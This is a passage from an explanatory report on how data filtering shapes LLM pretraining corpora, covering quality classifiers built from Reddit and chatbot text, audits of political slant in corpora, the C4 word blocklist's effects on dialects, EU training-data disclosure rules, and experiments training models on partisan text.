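5. Keep the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

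To compare different sets of good examples, Li and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters and tested them on 22 tasks. On their scale, random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Good examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| Chatbot instructions and r/explainlikeimfive answers | 41.0 |
| None (no classifier) | 38.3 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
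| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

Filtering for pages like the ones Reddit users had linked to worked worse than using no classifier. Li and colleagues caution that they could not fully explore how much results vary between training runs, but the two Reddit-based filters differ by more than six points.

The winning filter probably did well partly because many of the tests consist of questions, and pages that answer questions should help a model with those. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* similarly found that models do better when their corpus and the test use similar vocabulary. Since the comparison combines chatbot instructions and Reddit answers, it doesn't show how much either contributed.

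It also doesn't show that votes mattered. The bad examples were random web pages rather than unpopular answers from the same subreddit, so the classifier learned how explanations differ from the average web page, not how popular explanations differ from unpopular ones. Using the third most popular answer to each question might have produced nearly the same filter. The choice of subreddit probably mattered more, along with its rules, which require direct replies to be explanations and forbid loaded questions.

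#### The filter and human judges

People's judgments were a poor guide to which filter would work best. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to mark 499 web pages as good or bad for training, considering how useful each page was and whether it contained harmful content, such as vulgar language. Three people judged each page, and they agreed 71% of the time on average.

The best and worst fastText filters matched these judgments about equally well, each with a 73% chance of ranking a randomly chosen good page above a bad one. AskLLM, a filter that uses a language model to assess each page, reached 82%. Yet models trained on the pages it selected scored about 28.5, while models trained on the pages selected by several of the fastText filters scored above 31. (These were smaller models, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.) Li and colleagues suggest that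 human curators might choose too narrow a range of text.

AskLLM's instructions also included a question about harmful content. AskLLM lost because the researchers chose filters by test performance, and leaving out abuse doesn't raise a filter's score on such tests. If the winning classifier passes on a community's values, it does so as a side effect.

### Repeating the top pages

This method was still in use at the end of 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data. The Olmo 3 classifier uses the same two kinds of good example as Li and colleagues' classifier, plus two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat.

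They sorted their web pages into 24 topics, such as politics, health and religion, and divided each topic into 20 equal-sized quality tiers. They discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and included the remaining pages more often the higher they ranked, up to an average of seven copies per page in the top tier. Their example curve reaches this limit, so the model would see each page in the top 5% seven times.

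How far this changes the mix depends on how much text they needed from a topic. The largest possible share for the top 5% is

0.05 × 7 / average number of copies per page

where the average includes discarded pages, which count as zero.

| Average copies per page | Largest share the top 5% can supply |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | 63% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 17.5% |

The first row matches the web text as a whole, since Ettinger and colleagues planned to use about 4.5 trillion tokens from a collection of about 8 trillion. Pages that made up 5% of the collection could therefore provide nearly two-thirds of the web text used in training. In topics where the builders wanted more text than they had, lower-ranked pages made up a larger share.

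For example, suppose step-by-step explanations make up 20% of the pages in the top tier and 10% in every other tier, and the top tier supplies 63% of the training text. Step-by-step explanations would then make up 10.5% of the original collection and about 16% of the training text. Keeping only the top 10%, as Li and colleagues did, would raise their share to 15%, so the two methods have similar effects in this case. Neither method would increase the share of an opinion that is equally common in every tier.

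Small test models did better with this curve than with any simple cutoff. Keeping only the top 5% and repeating it 11 times gave the worst results on general questions, which again suggests that selection can be too narrow.

The classifier compares each page only with others on the same topic, so it cannot reduce the share of political or religious text. The builders set the topic shares separately by training many tiny models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on their tests. They ended up with much more science and software. A discussion forum about family life could therefore make up less of the training data, even if its pages didn't score badly on quality, because its topic did little to improve the test results.

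The builders used the same classifier again in midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens after the main pretraining. Pages from the top two quality tiers made up 22.5% of those tokens. Another 5% came from a crawl of mostly scientific and educational sites, which the builders also filtered with the classifier.

### Using posts and their scores directly

The *Olmo 3* midtraining text also includes rewritten material from Reddit itself. Ettinger and colleagues chose subreddits that seemed academically relevant and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turn pairs of posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. These questions supplied 5.9% of the midtraining tokens. In a trial, making them half of a 10-billion-token training mix raised scores on a widely used knowledge test by 3 points compared with web pages alone.

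Rewriting removes most of a forum's tone but may keep its opinions. If a commenter on an economics subreddit takes one side of a dispute, the rewritten question could present that side as the correct answer. The model would then learn it as a fact, without the replies in which other users disagreed.

Soldaini and colleagues kept the original wording for the Reddit part of Dolma and used scores to choose comments. They dropped comments scoring below 3, the same cutoff as WebText, partly because low scores are more common in emotionally charged discussions. In practice, this rule mainly removes comments that few people noticed.

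They also excluded 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that contained a lot of adult material. Such a list removes everything from a banned subreddit like r/The_Donald, including polite comments that moderators left up and voters liked. The list of excluded subreddits could affect the political balance of a corpus more than the score cutoff does.

Builders can also use scores without discarding low-scoring answers. When Meta's researchers prepared Stack Exchange text for LLaMA, the company's 2023 model, they sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score. A model trained on this text learns that a question is usually followed by the answer voters preferred.

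### Whose writing gets a high score?

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description. Their examples of good text were equal parts OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books, so pages chosen by Reddit votes made up a third. They tested the classifier on articles from American high school newspapers, since they could link each school to census data about its area. The collection held 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools.

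Articles from cities, wealthier areas and areas with more college graduates received higher scores. Each difference was modest after the researchers adjusted for the others:

| Difference between schools | Difference in average quality score |
|---|---|
| 14 percentage points more of the county's population is urban | +1 point |
| 17 percentage points more adults have degrees | +1 point |
| Home values are twice as high | +1 point |
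| The school has four times as many students | +1 point |

Together, the estimates predict a gap of about 11 points between a school in an entirely rural county and one in an entirely urban county where homes cost four times as much and the share of adults with degrees is 40 percentage points higher. However, all the factors in the analysis combined explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

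Subject matter had a larger effect. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. The classifier scores articles by their words and short phrases, so an article praising Trump and one condemning him could both score well by resembling political news. OpenWebText contained plenty of political news, since its links run to the end of 2017 and cover the 2016 election.

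The scores had little to do with accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues compared about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets with 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no significant difference in their scores. On 12,100 English exam essays, the classifier's scores varied far more with the question than with the examiners' marks. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Prizewinning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

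These results apply to a classifier modelled on GPT-3's. One trained on r/explainlikeimfive might rank the same newspapers differently, because its examples of good text are much less like professional journalism. It is also hard to attribute the preference for wealthy, urban writers to Reddit's voters, because Wikipedia and published books have similar biases.

Filters can disadvantage minorities even when nobody has chosen examples for them to follow. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that drops documents whose word frequencies are unusual for the corpus. When they added Chinese text equal to 1% of the size of an English corpus, the filter treated nearly all the Chinese as noise. It began to accept Chinese once there was enough of it. The researchers consider this sensible because a model can't learn a language from so little text.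 But a similar preference for common text could also work against dialects and unusual kinds of writing.

### Explanatory style or values?

A classifier like Li and colleagues' combines what it has learned about individual words and word pairs, so it cannot follow an argument and can detect an opinion only through vocabulary. Supporters and opponents of a policy often have different names for it, and if popular Reddit answers mostly used one side's name, pages using the other might score slightly lower. But because the bad examples are random web pages, the phrases people use when they explain things, such as "this means" or "for example", should be much stronger signals.

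However, style and values are not entirely separate. A page explaining how courts handle evictions is much more like an r/explainlikeimfive answer than a tenant's account of being forced out of an apartment. A model trained on text chosen for that resemblance would still learn about eviction, but more often from an observer's viewpoint than a tenant's. The filter would probably also disfavor religious testimony, campaign speeches and angry personal posts. The remaining text might sound more neutral even if the filter treated left-wing and right-wing text alike.

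Abuse should score low too, because insults are rare in explanations and chatbot responses. The classifier could therefore filter out some abuse from sites without moderators. It would be an unreliable substitute for moderation, since a calmly written page defending a hateful idea might score well.

The evidence for any effect on political or moral values is indirect. Li and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues chose their filters using tests of abilities such as reading, knowledge and reasoning, which would not reveal a shift in opinion. Gururangan and colleagues found that newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties received higher scores, but this is a simple correlation. Such counties also tend to be more urban and better educated, so the higher scores may reflect those differences rather than the opinions in the articles.

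Any skew in values might not come mainly from Reddit's voters. In *The Pile*, all the classifier's good examples depended on Reddit votes, but for the DCLM classifier only half did. Three of the four sources behind the *Olmo 3* classifier consist largely of text written by chatbots, which companies had already trained to be polite and helpful and to avoid certain subjects. A filter that looks for similar pages may therefore pass on the habits of earlier AI assistants as well as those of a subreddit.

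## What values do audits find in finished corpora?

Researchers audit finished corpora to measure the opinions that remain after filtering. They usually sample documents and label the opinions each one expresses. Most of these audits look at politics, and they generally find more left-leaning than right-leaning text. The source of the imbalance is much harder to identify from an audit.

### How an audit works

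In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the text behind three families of open models. They revised the study in 2026 to include Olmo 3. The revised version covers four pretraining corpora: the Pile; RefinedWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl used for the Falcon models; Dolma 3, used for Olmo 3's main pretraining; and Dolmino 3, used for its midtraining. It also covers two post-training datasets, one of example conversations and one of preference judgments.

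The researchers first drew random samples of 200,000 documents each from the Pile and RefinedWeb, and of between 193,000 and 314,000 from each of the older Olmo 2 datasets. A sample of 200,000 is large enough that if 4% of the documents in a corpus lean left, the share in the sample will usually be within a tenth of a percentage point of that figure.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labeled each document left, right or neutral. Neutral included everything without politics, such as recipes. The researchers defined left and right in American terms and told the models to look for partisan vocabulary, such as "death tax" on the right and "estate tax" on the left. If only one model chose a side, the researchers used that model's label. If the models chose opposite sides, the researchers used Gemma's.

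Third, the researchers checked the labels against human ratings of 2,923 articles from popular American news outlets. The annotators had postgraduate degrees in relevant subjects.

| Type of article | Qwen3.5 labelled correctly | Gemma 4 labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 51% | 50% |
| Neutral | 90% | 91% |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 68% |

Each model missed half of the left-leaning articles, usually by labeling them neutral. The test set contained 1.8 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but the ratio would be 1.2 using Qwen's labels alone and 1.4 using Gemma's. Combining the models recovers some of the missed articles. If the models make the same mistakes on ordinary web pages, the real imbalance in a corpus is larger than the reported one.

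Neutral pages mislabelled as political could have the opposite effect. About 61% of the test articles were political, compared with about 5% of the documents in the pretraining corpora. If the models wrongly assigned a side to 2% of the neutral web pages, those pages would make up about a third of all the documents labelled political. The first version of the study used a different model, which mislabelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. That ratio of 2.6 is close to the imbalance that version reported for the pretraining corpora. Chatterjee (2026) compared models' ideology labels with experts' and concluded that such labels may be reliable for the direction of an effect but not its size.

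### Left outnumbers right

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset:

| Data | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Left-leaning share of political documents |
|---|---|---|
| Four pretraining corpora | 1.66 to 2.55 | 62% to 72% |
| Preference judgments | about 4.5 | 82% |
| Example conversations | about 6.3 | 86% |

Political documents made up 5.4% of the pretraining corpora on average and 2.5% of the post-training data.

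As a check that does not depend on labelling each document, the researchers also counted documents from 94 news outlets that they had classed as left- or right-leaning. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents. But 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning, so this is weaker support than it seems. The left-leaning share would have been 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents.

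Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a longer list of outlets and got a different result for FineWeb, where the hyperpartisan right slightly outweighed the hyperpartisan left. But their figures cover only the extremes, so moderately left-leaning newspapers could account for the difference between the two studies.

The final step of an audit is to trace documents to their sources. In the first version of their study, Ceron and colleagues did this for the main pretraining and midtraining text of Olmo 2, looking at the 25 most common sources on each side.

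| Source | Main pretraining, left | Main pretraining, right | Midtraining, left | Midtraining, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 12% | 17% | 7% | 21% |
| Established news outlets | 11% | 7% | 14% | 1% |

The builders filtered the midtraining text more strictly than the main corpus. Right-leaning documents were about as common in it (1.7%, compared with 1.5%), but hardly any came from established newspapers. The prominent right-leaning sources included blogs and two fundamentalist Christian sources, Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. The main left-leaning sources in both stages were the *Guardian* and *HuffPost*. A model trained on this text could learn to associate left-wing opinions with professional journalism and right-wing ones with personal blogs, and counting left- and right-leaning documents would not reveal this.

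### Do models share their corpus's positions?

Ceron and colleagues also measured positions on eight policy issues. They labelled each political document as supporting, opposing or neutral on each issue, then asked the models about the same issues. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for the main Olmo 2 corpus, leaving out neutral documents.

| Policy | Documents in favour | Side that usually favours it |
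|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 80% | Left |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights | 79% | Left |
| Expanded welfare state | 77% | Left |
| Open foreign policy | 62% | Left |
| Law and order | 42% | Right |
| Restrictive migration policy | 41% | Right |
| Liberal economic policy, such as deregulation | 24% | Right |
| Restrictive financial policy, such as budget cuts | 22% | Right |

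The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's positions on the eight issues and those in its training data. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of positions rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of models and datasets. It was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model and Dolma 3, and 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. The correlation for Pythia and the Pile was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

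These correlations are imprecise because each is calculated from only eight points. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of issues is a bigger problem. The left usually favours four of the policies and the right favours the other four, so any two sources that both lean left will tend to correlate strongly. A model that took the left-wing side of all eight issues with equal force, whatever its training text contained, would have a correlation of 0.93 with the percentages in the table. A result of 0.92 therefore shows little more than that the model and the corpus both lean left.

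There is some evidence of a closer match between models and their training data. Both the documents and most of the models had their weakest position on law and order. On migration, Pythia was the only model that slightly favoured restriction, and its training corpus, the Pile, was the most evenly divided of the pretraining corpora, with 46% of documents in favour. These are only two issues, and Ceron and colleagues stress that their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model.

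#### Thirty-two court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used more questions and found a weaker relationship. The questions covered 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had already said whether they agreed with each ruling. The researchers put the same questions to eight post-trained models and collected 30 answers per case from each. They then searched five corpora by keyword for relevant documents and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. For a case about lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma.

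The best test used two versions of OLMo, because only these models were known to have been trained on exactly the corpus being searched, Dolma. Their answers correlated with the documents in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. Both models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the public, Democrats or Republicans.

But GPT-4o's answers also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. Six of the eight models correlated with all three corpora. Models can therefore resemble a corpus whether or not they were trained on it, because most web text has similar leanings. One of the two exceptions, the multilingual model BLOOMZ, did not correlate with its own training corpora.

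The labelling method could also inflate such correlations, because both studies used a language model to judge the documents. If that model tends to rate ambiguous text as matching its own leanings, and most language models lean the same way, corpora and models will look more alike than they are. Xu and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings for 80 documents and found a rank correlation of 0.68, which does not rule out this effect.

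#### Social and economic issues in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines 15 political topics in the older C4 corpus. It had a language model label documents while playing people with different politics, to reduce the influence of any one viewpoint. It also used equivalence tests, which can show that a lean is too small to matter, not just that none was detected.

C4 leaned strongly left on social subjects such as abortion, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, but was relatively balanced on economic topics. The economic result conflicts with the table above, in which more than three-quarters of the documents that took a side opposed deregulation and budget cuts. The two studies used different corpora and defined their topics differently, so it isn't clear which result is more reliable. The left lean on social issues is better supported because both studies found it.

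### Why do differently filtered corpora agree?

Ceron and colleagues compared the four pretraining corpora and found an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight issues. The Pile and RefinedWeb were almost identical, at 0.997, despite being filtered differently. The builders of the Pile filtered web pages with a classifier trained on Reddit users' choices, while the builders of RefinedWeb relied mainly on simple rules. Using Reddit votes to select pages appears to have made no difference to the politics of the resulting corpus.

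One explanation is that the slant exists before anyone filters the text. All four corpora come largely from the web, so they draw on the same popular sites and writers. If left-leaning writers produce more of the political text online, most random or politically neutral filters would leave the imbalance intact.

Another possibility is that the comparison is too coarse to detect what filtering does. The problem with the eight issues applies here too, since any two left-leaning corpora will correlate strongly. Correlation also ignores how strong a position is. If a filter doubled the margin between support and opposition on every issue, the correlation between the original and filtered corpora would be 1.

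More direct comparisons do show differences. The left-leaning share of political documents varied by about ten percentage points between the pretraining corpora. The Pile and RefinedWeb also differed significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 on foreign and economic policy, and their positions on economic policy differed in strength by roughly a factor of two. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation keeps the direction of a corpus's positions but can change their strength.

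A third possibility is that the filters share a bias. None of the four corpora is an unfiltered crawl, so comparing them would not reveal a bias that every builder introduced. It also would not reveal a bias that arose on the websites themselves. For example, if moderators across the web had removed more posts from one side, all four corpora would show the effect equally.

The agreement makes it unlikely that one builder's unusual choices created the slant, but researchers need the unfiltered text to test for a shared bias.

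### When one word removes a page

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version they recreated without its word filter. C4's builders had started with Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl and dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

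| | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

The list removed a much larger share of the text than of the documents, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. On a forum, a single swear word in one comment is enough to remove a thread of 200, however carefully moderators had dealt with the other 199.

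Most of the removed text was not pornography. The researchers sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, and the mainly sexual groups contained only 31% of the documents. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample the researchers read, 36% of the removed pages mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these pages discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

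The list also removed some dialects far more often than others:

| Most likely dialect of the page | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Words that are insults in one community can be friendly in another, and the blocklist did not account for this. But the blocklist explains only part of why so little African American English remains in C4. Pages in African American English make up 0.07% of the finished corpus and, judging by the removal rates, made up only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. The earlier scarcity could come from C4's other filters, from who publishes web pages, or from the software that identified dialects, which was trained on tweets.

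Dodge and colleagues also found that the text's tone depended on its source. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" or "Arab". Across C4, 73.2% of these words were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 percentage points, and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model built on a model pretrained on C4 also favoured Jewish people over Arab people, though the researchers did not show that the text caused this. A filter could therefore change how a corpus portrays an ethnic group by changing the mix of news sites, even if it removes no insults.

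*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes lists of toxic words and banned domains as still-popular filtering methods. Some builders now apply them more narrowly. *FLUX* (2026) checks for bad words in a page's web address instead of its text, and rejects pages from any site on a public blocklist. In a test on part of a 2025 crawl, the site blocklist removed only 0.26% of the text, much less than C4's word list removed. But banning a site discards everything its members wrote there.

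### Whose websites pass the filters?

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines how filters affect different kinds of author. The researchers found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page where people or organizations describe themselves, and used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and countries. They then ran another page from each site through ten filters that developers had used for language models.

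Four of the filters were quality classifiers that differed only in their examples of good text. For each one, the researchers looked at which pages scored in the top and bottom 10%. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to occupation, each group would contain about 10% of every occupation's pages.

| Examples of good text | Often in the top 10% | Often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit, as for the Pile | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%), data scientists (35%) | Home inspectors (31%), realtors (26%) |
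| Wikipedia | Sopranos (33%), conductors (32%), composers (31%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

The Reddit-based classifier gave high scores to pages by the kinds of people one might expect to find on Reddit. This seems to be mostly because of the pages' subject matter, since pages about software and news also scored high. In a statistical comparison, a website's topic generally mattered more to its score than its owner's region or whether the owner was a person or an organization. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations also scored higher, but the relationship was small.

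Nearly all the filters favored pages by individuals over pages by organizations, even on the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected filters to favor the polished writing of organizations. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

The study measured whose writing passes a filter, but not what those people believe. If game developers and home inspectors have different politics on average, the Reddit-based filter would shift the balance of opinion in a corpus, but nobody can work out the size of the shift from these figures. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter separately, whereas corpus builders usually combine several.

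### Could moderators have caused the slant?

A finished corpus shows the combined effect of what people wrote and what was later removed. If it contains two left-leaning posts for every right-leaning one, left-leaning people may have written twice as many posts, or both sides may have written the same number and someone removed half of the right-leaning ones. The ratio would be the same in both cases. Dodge and colleagues could isolate the effect of a blocklist because Common Crawl still held the pages that the blocklist removed. The same comparison can't detect posts that moderators deleted before the crawler arrived, because those posts are missing from both Common Crawl and the filtered corpus.

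Even so, ordinary removals can't explain most of the leftward slant unless other sites moderate far more heavily than the subreddits that Ye and colleagues studied. To turn an even split between left- and right-leaning posts into the ratios that Ceron and colleagues found, moderators would have had to remove between 40% and 61% of right-leaning posts and no left-leaning ones. In the strictest subreddit that Ye and colleagues studied, moderators removed only about 22% of comments.

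This calculation doesn't rule out a larger role for community bans or self-censorship. The imbalance may also come mostly from other causes. The average user in the study by Huang and colleagues was somewhat left of centre, and much of the political text in these corpora comes from news sites and blogs, which have no volunteer moderators like Reddit's. News sites also differ widely in how much they block crawlers.

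State censorship raises the same problem on a larger scale. Lantern, which makes software for bypassing internet censorship, summarizes a 2025 study that searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media domains and found text from 325 of them. An audit could estimate how much state media a corpus contains. But if the corpus holds little criticism of the Chinese government from Chinese users, the audit can't show how much criticism censors removed and how much people never wrote.

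Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides page counts by domain for 96 crawls and the web addresses in three training corpora, including C4 and RefinedWeb. Researchers can use these to check whether filtering removed a larger share of a forum's pages than of a newspaper's.

### What developers must disclose

All these audits depend on open corpora or on Common Crawl, because the largest AI companies do not release their training text. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training text. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum a summary must contain.

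In the summary of their training data, developers must list the top 10% of the website domains they collected text from, ranked by amount of content, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The summary must cover every stage of training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers must name their crawlers and give the period of collection.

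The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

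The top 10% of domains should cover most of the text, since a few large sites often dominate a corpus, as they did in OpenWebText. Researchers could match the names to ratings of news outlets, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did for FineWeb, to get a rough idea of the politics of a company's sources. However, the rule requires only the names, not the amount of text from each domain. Before the official template came out, Open Future (2024) proposed one that asked for a weighted list and the criteria that crawlers use to choose links.

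Domain names reveal even less about moderation. All of Reddit is one domain, so r/AskHistorians and a forum for conspiracy theories would share a single entry. The list covers scraped content, so posts that a company receives under a licence might not appear in it. The list also can't show whether a company copied a thread before or after moderators acted, or whether it filtered posts by score. The Commission designed the summary largely to help copyright holders find out whether developers used their work, and a website's name may be enough for that.

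## Does training on one community's text change a model's dispositions?

Training a model further on one community's text can change its political answers, its tone and how readily it follows harmful instructions. Most of the measured changes are modest. They vary a lot between models, and some appear whatever text researchers use. These experiments can still show whether changing the text changes the model, unlike the correlations that Ceron and colleagues found.

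Most of the experiments use continued pretraining, in which researchers train an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, using the same kind of word prediction as before. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. If researchers train two copies of a model identically except for the texts, any difference between the copies should come from the texts or from random variation between runs.

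### Left and right subreddits

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, worked with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. They built six collections of similar size, of left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist text from Reddit and news outlets. The partisan Reddit text came from lists of left-wing and right-wing subreddits, and the "centre" Reddit text came from subreddits that aren't about politics. Before training, they used a classifier to remove text that looked hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

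The researchers measured the models' politics with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives scores from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (liberal to conservative). RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote free responses, which another model classified as agreement or disagreement.

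The models generally moved left or right in line with the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the most striking case, text from left-wing subreddits moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other changes were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 for news. The 1.60 can't be a plain average of the sizes of the three Reddit shifts, because the six-point shift alone would make that average at least 2. Shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

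Even with longer training and more text, RoBERTa's economic score stayed near the centre and its social score never approached either end of the scale. When the researchers split each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the later text usually left the models further from the centre. Two dumps of the same subreddits could therefore have different effects if they cover different years.

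The hate filter had removed the most hateful text from all six collections, yet models trained on them still acquired different leanings. Moderators who enforce only civility would probably also leave much of a forum's political slant in place. But the researchers did not train models on the unfiltered text, so the experiment can't show how much the filter affected the models' leanings.

The political compass test is a crude measure. Feng and colleagues list complaints that its scoring is unclear, its statements are vague and it has a libertarian bias. RoBERTa's position also depends entirely on the probabilities it assigns to words in 62 nearly identical gaps, and filling gaps is very different from arguing for a policy.

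#### Different models catch different hate speech

Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The table gives the models' scores for hate speech against four groups. Higher scores are better.

| Target | Left Reddit | Right Reddit | Left news | Right news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
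| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |

The researchers conclude that left-leaning models are better at catching hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models at catching it against men and white people. The results for both kinds of text support the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the model trained on right-wing subreddits was the worst of the four at catching hate speech against men.

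The models showed a similar split in misinformation detection. Models trained on left-leaning text were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from CNN or the *New York Times*, and models trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. Training on right-wing Reddit text lowered overall accuracy on this task from 88.8% to 86.0%.

Gaps of one or two points would hardly matter to someone chatting with a model, but they matter more if a platform or dataset builder uses such a classifier to filter millions of comments. One community's text could then affect which comments stay up on another site or enter the next training corpus.

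### Can a model answer a survey for Republicans?

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) further trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats, then compared the models with real people. They judged each user's party by the politicians the user followed. The most likely word after "Dr. Fauci is a" was "liar" for the Republican model and "hero" for the Democratic one.

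The researchers compared the models with an April 2020 survey in which 3,080 American adults rated 30 public figures and social groups from 0 to 100. All the tweets were older than the survey. For each name, both models wrote 1,000 continuations of a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the", and a classifier marked each one as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers predicted that the party whose model was more positive about a name would also rate it higher in the survey.

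| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always guessing that Democrats gave the higher rating | 70% |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch on the tweets | 90.7% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets containing the surname or group name | 93.3% |
| GPT-3, prompted to answer as a Democrat or a Republican | 93.3% |
| GPT-2 with continued pretraining on the tweets | 97.3% |

The best method beat searching the tweets by only four percentage points, which is about one more correct answer out of 30 names. The models had also trained on their tweets ten times, and roughly two-thirds of the text they generated in the researchers' check was already in the training data. They had learned the community's likes and dislikes, but largely by memorizing its posts.

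A community's tweets also reflect its members' views imperfectly. Both models' responses about Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination, were very positive, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that this reflects Twitter's user base more than Republicans' opinion of him.

Later projects have applied the idea to Reddit. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) trained a version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, on comments and replies from political subreddits to produce persuasive replies in each community's style and ideology. *STEER-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark for newer models, contains example instructions and multiple-choice questions based on 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, in areas such as gender. Its Reddit posts all date from 2024, to reduce the chance that a model had already seen them in pretraining. Both projects are about getting a model to reproduce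 a community's outlook on purpose, rather than a model picking it up by accident from a general corpus.

### Popular posts and ignored posts

None of these experiments separates the posts a community liked from the ones it ignored. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, came closer with a million posts from X. They measured a post's popularity as the sum of its likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The "junk" set contained posts shorter than 30 tokens with a popularity above 500, and the control set contained posts longer than 100 tokens with no engagement. Each set had 1.22 million tokens.

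The researchers trained four existing assistant models (one from Meta's Llama 3 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family) on each set. They then briefly trained every model on the same example instructions so that it could still answer questions. They tested the models' science reasoning, ability to find information in a long text, and responses to harmful requests. GPT-4o rated those responses for risk.

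The researchers later added two more comparisons for Llama 3, one using random posts from X and one using ordinary web pages from C4. All the scores below have a maximum of 100, and a higher risk score is worse.

| Text used for further training of Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | Long texts | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
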